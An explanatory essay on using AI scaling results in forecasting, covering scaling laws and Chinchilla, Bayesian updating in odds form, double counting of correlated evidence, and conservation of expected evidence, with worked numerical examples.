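# How AI scaling results should change forecasts, and how to avoid counting the same evidence twice

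## What scaling results are, and how evidence changes a forecast

Scaling in artificial intelligence means giving a known kind of model more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more training data or more computation. A scaling result is a report that a model trained or run with more of these resources performs better than a smaller one. AI forecasts often take the form of a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated capability. Forecasters have to decide whether a timeline should change when a new model beats the last one, given that the previous few models also beat their predecessors.

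Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 is an ordinary example. The AI developer's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), claimed improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that the new model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark (a standard test) of programming by AI agents, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said, "The frontier changed hands again this week." The word "again" was fair, because by 26 November Kan, Megalaa and colleagues had ranked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

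A product launch is a mixed scaling result, because its gains can come from both scale and better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell how much of a gain came from each.

### What developers scale

The three classic quantities are parameters, training data and training compute. Developers measure data in tokens (words or fragments of words) and compute in arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Any two of the quantities therefore determine the third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models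 has recently grown about fivefold a year, and datasets about 2.5-fold.

Two further quantities have joined the list. One is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a trained model for good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and penalise bad ones. The other is computation at the time of use, which lets a model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Since January 2025, according to the same report, capability gains have come increasingly from these later stages and less from model size alone. The amounts can be large. Fable 5.2 in its strongest setting ranked first of 74 models on a composite index of tests, and it generated 275 million tokens in the process, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records. (The models differ in much else, so the comparison cannot isolate what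 the extra tokens bought.)

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, data or parameters. For language models, the usual error measure is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

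Researchers had found regular curves of this kind as early as 1993, but the name dates from 2020, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. It comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted a power law to the results:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is training compute, assuming the developer divides it sensibly between model size and data. C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 for ten, 2.11 for a hundred and 1.88 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss would take about a million times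 the compute.

The design of the network mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. This is a first warning to forecasters about counting the same evidence twice, since models that look quite different may fall on nearly the same curve for the same reason.

The simple formula cannot hold for ever, because it has the loss falling towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues said as much, though they saw no bend in their own data. Later versions add a floor. The form in common use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

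L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, e is the loss floor, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Scaling reduces only the loss above e, so if the floor is half of a model's loss, an 11% cut in the excess lowers the total by about 5.5%. The formula's source, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), also concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

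A modest extrapolation from such a curve is fairly safe, but a very long one is a guess, even though it comes from a formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the curve a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it may fail at levels of compute or data beyond present experience.

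### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is that further scaling of known methods will keep producing more general and capable AI. This is a much larger claim than any published scaling law, and a person can accept all of those laws and still doubt the hypothesis.

A scaling law predicts how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data tend to have similar abilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task and is not always predictable. Sometimes ability does not even rise steadily as loss falls. Commercial value is even harder to infer from a scaling law. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its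 technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that the independent writer Gwern published in response to GPT-3. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the version of GPT-2 Gwern compared it with. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. In the weak form, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and scale matters because each piece needs a lot of it.

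Gwern also extended the curve. A fitted formula close to Kaplan's gave a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times more compute. He wrote that he did not know what abilities such a model would have, and knew of no one who did. The essay lists reasons the idea might have failed: the necessary text might not have existed, the models might have needed to be impossibly large, or the architecture might have been unable to learn abstraction. Gwern admitted that he had expected the curves to bend by around 100 billion parameters.

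Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes how opinion of GPT-3 changed. At first, the consensus was that it was a disappointment, a vast expense for moderate gains on benchmarks. Six months later, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were explaining that they had seen the result coming. By May 2022, after a run of new generative models, the result was considered boringly obvious, mere engineering. This account is weak evidence about what most researchers thought, because it is one man's recollection and Gwern was a partisan with some grudges.

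The case is still useful because both verdicts are partly right. The loss was predictable; Gwern himself wrote in 2020 that the benefits of scale had continued as OpenAI forecast. But he described the ability to learn from examples in the prompt as unpredicted. People who later called GPT-3 obvious were conflating the loss with this ability. Gwern knows of no one who had quantitatively predicted that the ability would appear where it did, and a claim of foresight is hard to check without a recorded forecast.

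### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how much a belief should change when evidence comes in. Its most convenient version uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

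A forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI systems will handle many month-long professional projects on a computer by the end of 2030. A new model then passes a demanding test. The forecaster judges that a pass by this date had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises to about 33%.

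Counting cases shows why this works. Out of 100 possible futures, the claim is true in 20 and false in 80. The model passes in 12 of the 20 and in 24 of the 80. Once the forecaster sees the model pass, 36 futures remain possible, and the claim is true in 12 of them, or one third. The calculation doesn't use the size of the performance improvement. Even a very large improvement leaves the forecast unchanged if it was equally probable whether the claim was true or false, because its likelihood ratio is 1.

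Suppose a second test now comes in, also with a likelihood ratio of 2 when taken alone. It is tempting to multiply again, which gives odds of 4 to 4 and a probability of 50%. The step is sound if the two results are conditionally independent: once the truth or falsity of the claim is known, one result tells nothing about the other. This has to hold on both sides, when the claim is true and when it is false. (Dependence on the two sides could cancel by luck, but nobody can plan on that.)

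A forecaster can easily check whether two tests are independent if the claim is true and forget to check whether they are independent if it is false. Suppose the forecaster starts at 20%. If the claim is true, the model passes each test with 60% probability, independently, so it passes both 36% of the time. If the claim is false, it can pass only through leaked questions that both tests share, so it passes both 30% of the time and otherwise fails both. The likelihood ratio for the two passes together is 36 divided by 30, or 1.2, which raises the forecast to 23%. Multiplying the tests' separate likelihood ratios, which are 2 each, would wrongly raise it to 50%. The first pass alone raises the forecast to 33%, and the second lowers it, because after one pass a second is certain if the claim is false but only 60% likely if it is true.

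Results can be conditionally independent and still be correlated overall. Two people who look out of different windows will usually agree about whether it is raining because they both see the weather. Conditional independence fails when something other than the truth of the claim makes the results agree.

### Double counting

Double counting means updating a forecast more than once on the same observation because it arrives in several forms. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an everyday example in *The problem of dependency*. Someone wants to know whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Her friend Alex expects one. She then runs into Jessie, who expects one too. This feels like corroboration, but both friends may have heard the same radio forecast. If she started at 20% and the broadcast deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, she should be at 33% after talking to Alex and, if both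 friends are only repeating the radio, still at 33% after talking to Jessie. If she multiplies her odds by 2 twice, she reaches 50%.

Jessie's opinion may still deserve some weight, because she may have reasons of her own besides the broadcast, but it should count for less than the opinion of someone who didn't hear the broadcast. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources with a common background. All three situations can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they call for different corrections. In the experiments they review, lay people failed to see how redundant reports become when their sources relied on the same evidence, but judged the effect of a shared background rather better.

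Forecasters can make the same mistake with scaling results, where the shared source is the general fact that performance improves with scale instead of a radio forecast. Suppose five developers each announce a larger model that beats its predecessor, and a forecaster who began at 20% gives every announcement a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying by 2 five times raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all five announcements are only evidence of that general fact, the forecaster should multiply by 2 just once, which gives 33%. If the forecaster had already allowed for that fact in setting the 20%, the forecast should stay at 20%.

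But a forecaster who is too wary of counting one observation many times will make the opposite error and dismiss new information as old. They will treat the next GPT-3 as more of the same, reasoning that everyone already knew larger models do better, and will miss whatever the scaling curve did not predict.

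## Stating what a scaling result is evidence for

Both of these errors are easier to make when nobody has written down what a result is evidence for. "Scaling works" is too vague to have a likelihood ratio. A forecaster should first write out the question, such as whether AI systems will handle month-long projects by the end of 2030, and then list the claims that must all hold for scaling to bring that about.

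### Five claims in one forecast

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of its last one, and the loss matches the fitted curve's prediction. The table shows how this result might change a forecaster's probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still falling along the fitted curve | 90% | 99.4% |
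| Lower loss brings better performance on tasks | 90% | 90% |
| The curve will hold for several more tenfold increases in compute | 70% | 70% |
| The ability to handle month-long projects lies within that range | 45% | 45% |
| Developers will find the money, chips and data in time | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 20% | 23% |

The forecaster gave this result a 95% chance if the curve still held and a 5% chance if it had begun to bend. The likelihood ratio is 19, which raises the odds on the first claim from 9:1 to 171:1. The probability of the claim about month-long projects stays at 45%. Someone who thinks the ability is two tenfold increases away and someone who thinks it is twenty away both expected this loss, so the result is not evidence for either view.

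The overall forecast barely rises because the forecaster already had 90% confidence in the curve. One more point on the curve should also make its continuation a little more likely. Raising the probability of continuation from 70% to 75% would bring the total to 24%. Other kinds of news are relevant to other rows. A record score on a programming test is evidence about the link between loss and performance, and a company financing a larger data centre is evidence about money and chips.

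### The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, draw a similar distinction. Their weak form of the scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power law in compute, and their strong form is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. (Gwern used "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction.) They argue that observation could refute the weak form but not the strong one.

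The weak form would fail if loss stopped falling as compute grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still find it uninteresting, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. Even this form has to be stated with exact numbers. At one point they require an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35. The compute curve of Kaplan and colleagues has an exponent of −0.050 and would fail that test, although Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite the same work as a famous success.

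The strong form rests on an argument about compression. To predict text it has never seen, a model must capture the regularities behind the text, and the best way to do that may be to model the process that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued along these lines. But even if he was right, we can't infer from this which ability will appear at which loss. Researchers also tend to call an ability emergent only when it appears suddenly and unpredictably. If a large model lacks some ability, an advocate can always reply that the next one will have it. No failure can then weaken the claim, so new abilities shouldn't count as evidence for it.

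Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt the measurements. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which sudden jumps in arithmetic performance disappeared once the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. For example, if an answer is ten tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 80% to 90% to 98%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 35% to 82%. People's scores on different intelligence tests correlate, which gives psychologists some confidence that the tests measure one underlying ability, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that a language model's score on the same tests may not measure that ability. The two philosophical complaints are reasons to use several metrics and to record predictions before running the experiment.

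The argument succeeds against the strong form as people usually state it, but forecasters can fix it by naming an ability, a test and an amount of compute, so that the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Whether anyone can make such predictions more accurately than by guessing is an empirical question.

### Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, followed no trend, fluctuated or rose suddenly. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks on which a forecaster could have extended a simple line. Scale also helped on the tasks where scores rose suddenly, but a simple line would not have predicted those gains.

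Small changes in method also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved steadily with scale, while another group's scores went up and down. The second group offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. On a different test, one set of models showed no trend only because their losses were too close together, and a set with a wider range of losses did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data come from two projects that may share biases, and they add that better techniques may yet make these predictions reliable.

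Among models trained on the same data, loss corresponds to ability even when architectures differ, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that different models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. It adds that researchers had not tried the earlier prediction methods on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to what most timelines are about.

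Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a neural network, which predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But the network requires accuracies the model has already achieved as input, so it can't forecast a model's performance before training starts.

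A hard test poses a special problem, because small models score close to zero on it and leave no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models help. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or blend its choice of each token with that of a stronger model. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acts much like extra scale. They fit one formula to both:

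accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the level of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that are nearly guessing, A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and the β terms set how much extra compute has the same effect as a given hint. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help. They then set H to zero and C to its value for a large model to forecast that model's performance on the original test.

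The main experiment tested the Delphi family of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula was fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. It forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times more, to within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across five model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

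These were not forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the large models already existed and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after studying how accuracy behaved across whole families. The new method won 17 of the 19 comparisons in the body of the paper, but those comparisons leave out families in which every model scored above zero, where a standard curve has more usable data to fit. Repeated training runs also mattered. When most levels of compute had only a single run, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

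Still, this does answer Rushing and Gomez-Lavin for abilities that have a test and a set of worked solutions. It shows that a prediction about a named score can be specific enough to be proved wrong and accurate enough to be useful. Month-long projects have no comparable set of small steps up from zero, and this approach still can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Writing failure conditions in advance

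People who doubt scaling are often just as vague as its advocates. In one online discussion, participants separated several things that "scaling breaks down" might mean:

- The loss stops following its curve.
- The loss follows the curve, but performance on tasks stops improving.
- Performance improves too slowly to pay for further scaling.
- One of these failures happens even though developers have tried synthetic or better data.
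- No kind of model gains from scale in any reasonable sense, including reasoning models and agents.
- Nothing that developers can build in the next two to three years succeeds well enough to justify the next generation of computing clusters, at around $100 billion.

One participant took the scaling thesis to be that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work. On that reading, any of the last three outcomes would refute the thesis, poor returns would be strong evidence against it, and a bend in the loss curve would be the weakest evidence on the list. The bend ranks last because this thesis is about useful work, even though the loss curve is the best-measured part of the subject. Someone defending Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's weak form of the thesis would consider the bend the strongest evidence.

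Someone in the discussion argued that people who claim scaling works owe an equally specific statement. That seems right, but the list needs more work before either side can use it. People could still argue afterwards about what "in any reasonable sense" and "well enough" mean. A usable failure condition would name the test, the smallest gain that counts as success and the date by which it must appear. The different failures also call for different revisions, because a government could supply more money if funding ran out, but that would help little if the scaling curve had flattened.

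### Chinchilla and the direction of an update

A forecaster can understand a result and still not know which way to revise a forecast. The standard example is the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. Part of the disagreement came from a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with the setting adjusted.

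To check their answer, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much compute, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The large models of the time had evidently trained on too little data for their size. On average, 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

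One argument is that this shortens timelines, because developers could now get more from the compute they already had. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, gives the example of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. By the new formula, a model with 45 billion parameters and three times the data would have reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute. The argument assumes that the forecaster cares about a level of performance and that the extra data exist. If both are true, it is hard to dispute, because developers can still use the old recipe, so finding a better one cannot delay reaching that level.

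The opposite argument starts from the size of the brain. Before revising her timelines in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra had built her forecast by choosing a model size from estimates of the brain's computation and using a scaling law to work out how much data such a model would need. Her scaling law had data growing as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, while Chinchilla implied that it should grow as N. Going from one billion parameters to ten trillion, a rough figure for the brain, multiplies the data by about 1,600 under Cotra's rule and by 10,000 under Chinchilla's. If the two rules agree at one billion parameters, the brain-sized model needs 6.3 times as much data and compute under Chinchilla's rule as under Cotra's.

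This assumes that a model must be as large as a brain to do what people do. A commenter on Cotra's post objected that a brain can't double its data without living twice as long or having faster neurons, whereas a developer can collect more text. Brains may therefore be larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, and a much smaller model might match them. Another commenter replied that a larger network learns faster from the same data, and that intelligence is mostly learning speed. On this view, the brain's size matters for intelligence and doesn't just make up for limited data. But the same commenter also thought that Chinchilla's curve described one kind of network on one kind of data and was little evidence about brains.

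Nardo shows that the choice of biological comparison can reverse the answer by itself. Following Chinchilla's advice slows the growth of parameters and speeds up the growth of data. With Nardo's trend lines for compute, the typical language model would reach ten trillion parameters in mid-2029 instead of early 2027. But a forecaster might instead wait for models to train on as much data as human evolution supplied, which Nardo puts very crudely at 146 trillion tokens. That date moves from early 2030 to late 2027. The same paper makes one forecast about two and a half years later and the other about two and a half years earlier. (The dates are only illustrations, as the trends come from models published between 2018 and 2022.)

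Nardo and a commenter called Paradiddle also disagreed about future inventions. Nardo compared the models to a marathon runner who makes good time to the halfway point with her shoelaces untied. Learning that they are untied should raise your forecast for her second half, because she can tie them. People learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that the models have similar room to improve. Paradiddle replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while research programmes can stall for years for lack of an idea. Felix Hofstätter made a related point that if text runs short and progress depends on new ideas, timelines could lengthen, because ideas arrive less predictably than chips.

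For a question about what AI can do by a given date, the argument from performance is the better one, though a shortage of training data could undermine it. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in a July 2022 essay (recording from TYPE III AUDIO) that data was already limiting language models and that making them larger helped very little. Nardo used the essay's estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text to calculate that developers who followed Chinchilla would use it up by December 2023. The limit was not a firm one, since datasets were still growing when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared.

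The Chinchilla law has needed correction. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of the law's three fitting methods misjudges the best split between parameters and data, even when fitted to noise-free data. On published figures for Meta's Llama 3, the error amounts to 6.5% of the training compute. An automatic summary under Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that the research group Epoch also found inconsistencies in the law, and that fixing them shortened the timelines in Epoch's model. The 6.5% error is small compared with the 6.3-fold difference that comes from assuming a brain-sized model.

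### A template for the question

A well-posed question names a capability, a test, a date and the rival claims, and says what each claim predicts for the next model. For the month-long projects it might look like this:

- Capability: an AI system completes month-long professional projects on a computer without help.
- Test: 50 unpublished projects, each of which took a skilled professional about a month. Graders who do not know who did the work must pass at least 25.
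- Date: 31 December 2030.
- Rival claims: further scaling of known methods gets there in time (20%); models keep improving, but the projects need a method that nobody finds by then (50%); money, chips or data run short first (30%).

(A full list would also cover a new method that arrives in time. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short.) The forecaster then fills in what each claim predicts for a particular developer's next flagship model, before its release:

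| Observation | Scaling gets there | A method is missing | Resources run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats its predecessor on the usual benchmarks | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Completes at least a fifth of a fixed set of week-long projects | 50% | 15% | 30% |

Success on the usual benchmarks would raise the forecast from 20% to only 21%. Success on the week-long projects would raise it to 38%, and failure would lower it to 14%. The table has no row for the model's loss because developers of commercial models seldom publish it, and a prediction is useless if the forecaster never sees the outcome.

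## Judging how much an expected result should move the forecast

In the example that closed the last section, success on week-long projects raised the forecast from 20% to 38%, and failure lowered it to 14%. The forecaster can't choose those two numbers separately, because their average, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the original 20%. Before the release, the chance of success across the three rival claims was 26.5% (20% × 50%, plus 50% × 15%, plus 30% × 30%). The weighted average is therefore 26.5% of 37.7% plus 73.5% of 13.6%, which is 20%.

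### Conservation of expected evidence

This was no accident of the numbers. Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that a coherent forecaster's average expected future probability equals the present one. Let H be the claim and E the observation, and let P(H | E) be the probability of H once the forecaster has seen E. Then:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

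The first line is true because E either happens or doesn't. In the second line, each term is the chance of an observation times the probability of the claim given that observation, so the right-hand side is the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by those chances.

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is a priest's complaint from 1631 that witch trials treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of a woman's guilt, since witches were thought to try to appear good. A forecaster would make the same mistake by treating both a strong new model and a weak one as signs of short timelines, on the theory that the developer of the weak one is hiding something better. If a strong model raises the probability of short timelines, a weak one has to lower it.

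The rule works for any number of outcomes. Suppose the forecaster writes down a probable range for the next model's score on a fixed test before that model appears.

| Score | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Overall chance | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 5% | 25% | 21% | 4.8% |
| As expected | 65% | 60% | 61% | 21.3% |
| Better than expected | 30% | 15% | 18% | 33.3% |

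The average of the last column, weighted by the column before it, is 20%. The forecaster can still be 79% sure that the forecast is about to rise, because the most likely rise is only about one point, while the unlikely fall is 15. A forecaster should revise now only if the average of the later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, differs from the present one. A short reference entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, advises anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now, which is a mistake if taken literally.

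The size of a rise has a limit too. The chance that a probability will later multiply by x can't exceed 1 in x, because otherwise the average would be too high even if every other outcome sent it to zero. A forecaster at 20% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 40%, and at most 25% to ever reaching 80%. Falls look different at first. Someone at 10% may quite properly give a 60% chance to dropping to 5%, if the other 40% takes them to 17.5%. (The limit still applies to the probability that the claim is false, but this is already 90% and has little room to multiply.)

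People usually quote timelines as a median date, but the rule does not cover medians. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching some capability in 2030 and a 40% chance of reaching it in 2050, the median is 2030, and learning the truth can only leave it there or move it later. The rule does hold for the mean, which is 2038. It is safer to apply the check to the probability that AI will reach a stated capability by a stated date.

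### Carlsmith's argument

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to people, himself included, who became much more worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) after trying a new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense for people who hadn't expected AI to get so good so soon. But anyone who could see better models coming should already have been about as worried as they expected to be, on average, when the models arrived.

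In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate today should be 42%. But today they don't picture the model very vividly, so they guess 20% for the scary smart case and arrive at 18% overall. When they see that GPT-6 is scary smart, they jump to 50%. A sharp bettor could profit from this. The person would agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 then. By the time of the sale, they think it is worth $50.

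Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply only about an 8% risk if such AI arrives. On reflection, he expected that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing such AI, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The same check works on timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI can do month-long projects by 2030, is 80% sure that the next flagship model will be impressive, and knows from past launches that an impressive model would raise their forecast to about 35%. These numbers are inconsistent, because even if a disappointing model would lower the forecast to zero, the average forecast after the launch would be 28% (0.8 × 35%), which is higher than the current 20%.

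The rule doesn't determine which number is wrong, so the forecaster could either raise today's 20% or resolve to react less at the launch. Carlsmith compares the second case to a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely on the plane and rightly ignores this on the ground. For AI, he mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. With product launches, though, there is a reason to favor the earlier estimate. A launch that everyone expected is a weak signal, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

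Carlsmith anticipated several other objections. One concerns worries that can rightly grow before they shrink. Suppose someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. A sign after one mile will say if there is no waterfall. Their risk of death is 8% now, and they are 80% sure that it will soon be 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position, and should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the expected rise in this example is only from 8% to 10%, which is very different from a rise to 50%.

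Another objection is that people's probability estimates are too rough for this treatment. Nobody who gives a tiny probability to a potato becoming president has a worked-out distribution over what they will say when asked again. Carlsmith accepts this, and warns against keeping a bad estimate low to look consistent. A commenter added that economists have found financial markets "predictably updating" about interest rates, and argued that Bayesian learners will do this when the quantity they are tracking drifts slowly. A series of revisions in one direction therefore does not prove that a forecaster is irrational, though repeated underestimates are at least a reason to recheck the assumptions.

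Carlsmith also claims that people should generally expect to move towards the truth. *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019) presents a proof, by Mark Sellke, that this is compatible with conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster shouldn't expect the probability of any particular claim to change on average, but should expect to give more probability to whichever claim is true. In the three-outcome table, the later forecast averages 24% if the claim is true and 19% if it is false. Because the forecaster thinks the claim is four times as likely to be false as true, the overall average is still 20%. Individual results can still mislead. One reader gave the example of a traveller who grows more confident of safety with each mile that passes without a waterfall, even when there is one at the very end.

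### How often a forecast should move

Conservation fixes the average of future forecasts but doesn't directly determine how often they move. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, claimed that small updates should be surprisingly frequent. If someone's probability of an AI catastrophe starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time, at random, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice, but still thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

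The 2,500 comes from a general result in Augenblick and Rabin (2019), *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. For a coherent forecaster who starts at p and eventually learns the answer, the expected total is p(1 − p). Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the expected squares add up to the variance of the final probability, and that probability is either 0 or 1. Starting at 50%, the expected total is 0.25, which equals 2,500 one-point steps because each contributes 0.0001.

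The forecast for the month-long projects is 20%, so its squared changes should total 0.16 on average, the equivalent of 1,600 one-point steps. A jump from 20% to 38% equals a fifth of that total. A forecaster can exceed the average, but one who makes a jump like that at every flagship launch will soon look suspicious. Suppose the forecast rises from 20% to 30% at each launch and drifts back to 20% in the quiet months. If the forecaster is coherent, each rise has at most a two-thirds chance of happening and each fall at most seven-eighths, so the chance of ten full cycles is less than half a percent.

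Several readers objected to Kwa's random walk. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't require the changes to follow any particular pattern, and evidence may come in bursts. Kwa's main critic imagined a 50% risk spread evenly over ten years, with no warning before the catastrophe itself. In a typical week, the probability would then fall by about a tenth of a percentage point because another dangerous week had passed safely. Another reader expected forecasts in general to behave similarly, declining steadily as the deadline approaches, with occasional large jumps upwards.

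Kwa replied that his conclusion didn't depend on a true random walk. Stock markets also move in bursts, and the S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week, though it moves 10% only a couple of times a decade. He and the critic eventually agreed that some reasonable models produce an update of a point or more in most weeks and some don't. They also agreed that nobody should aim for such updates, because fixating on individual news stories is a poor way to think about a question.

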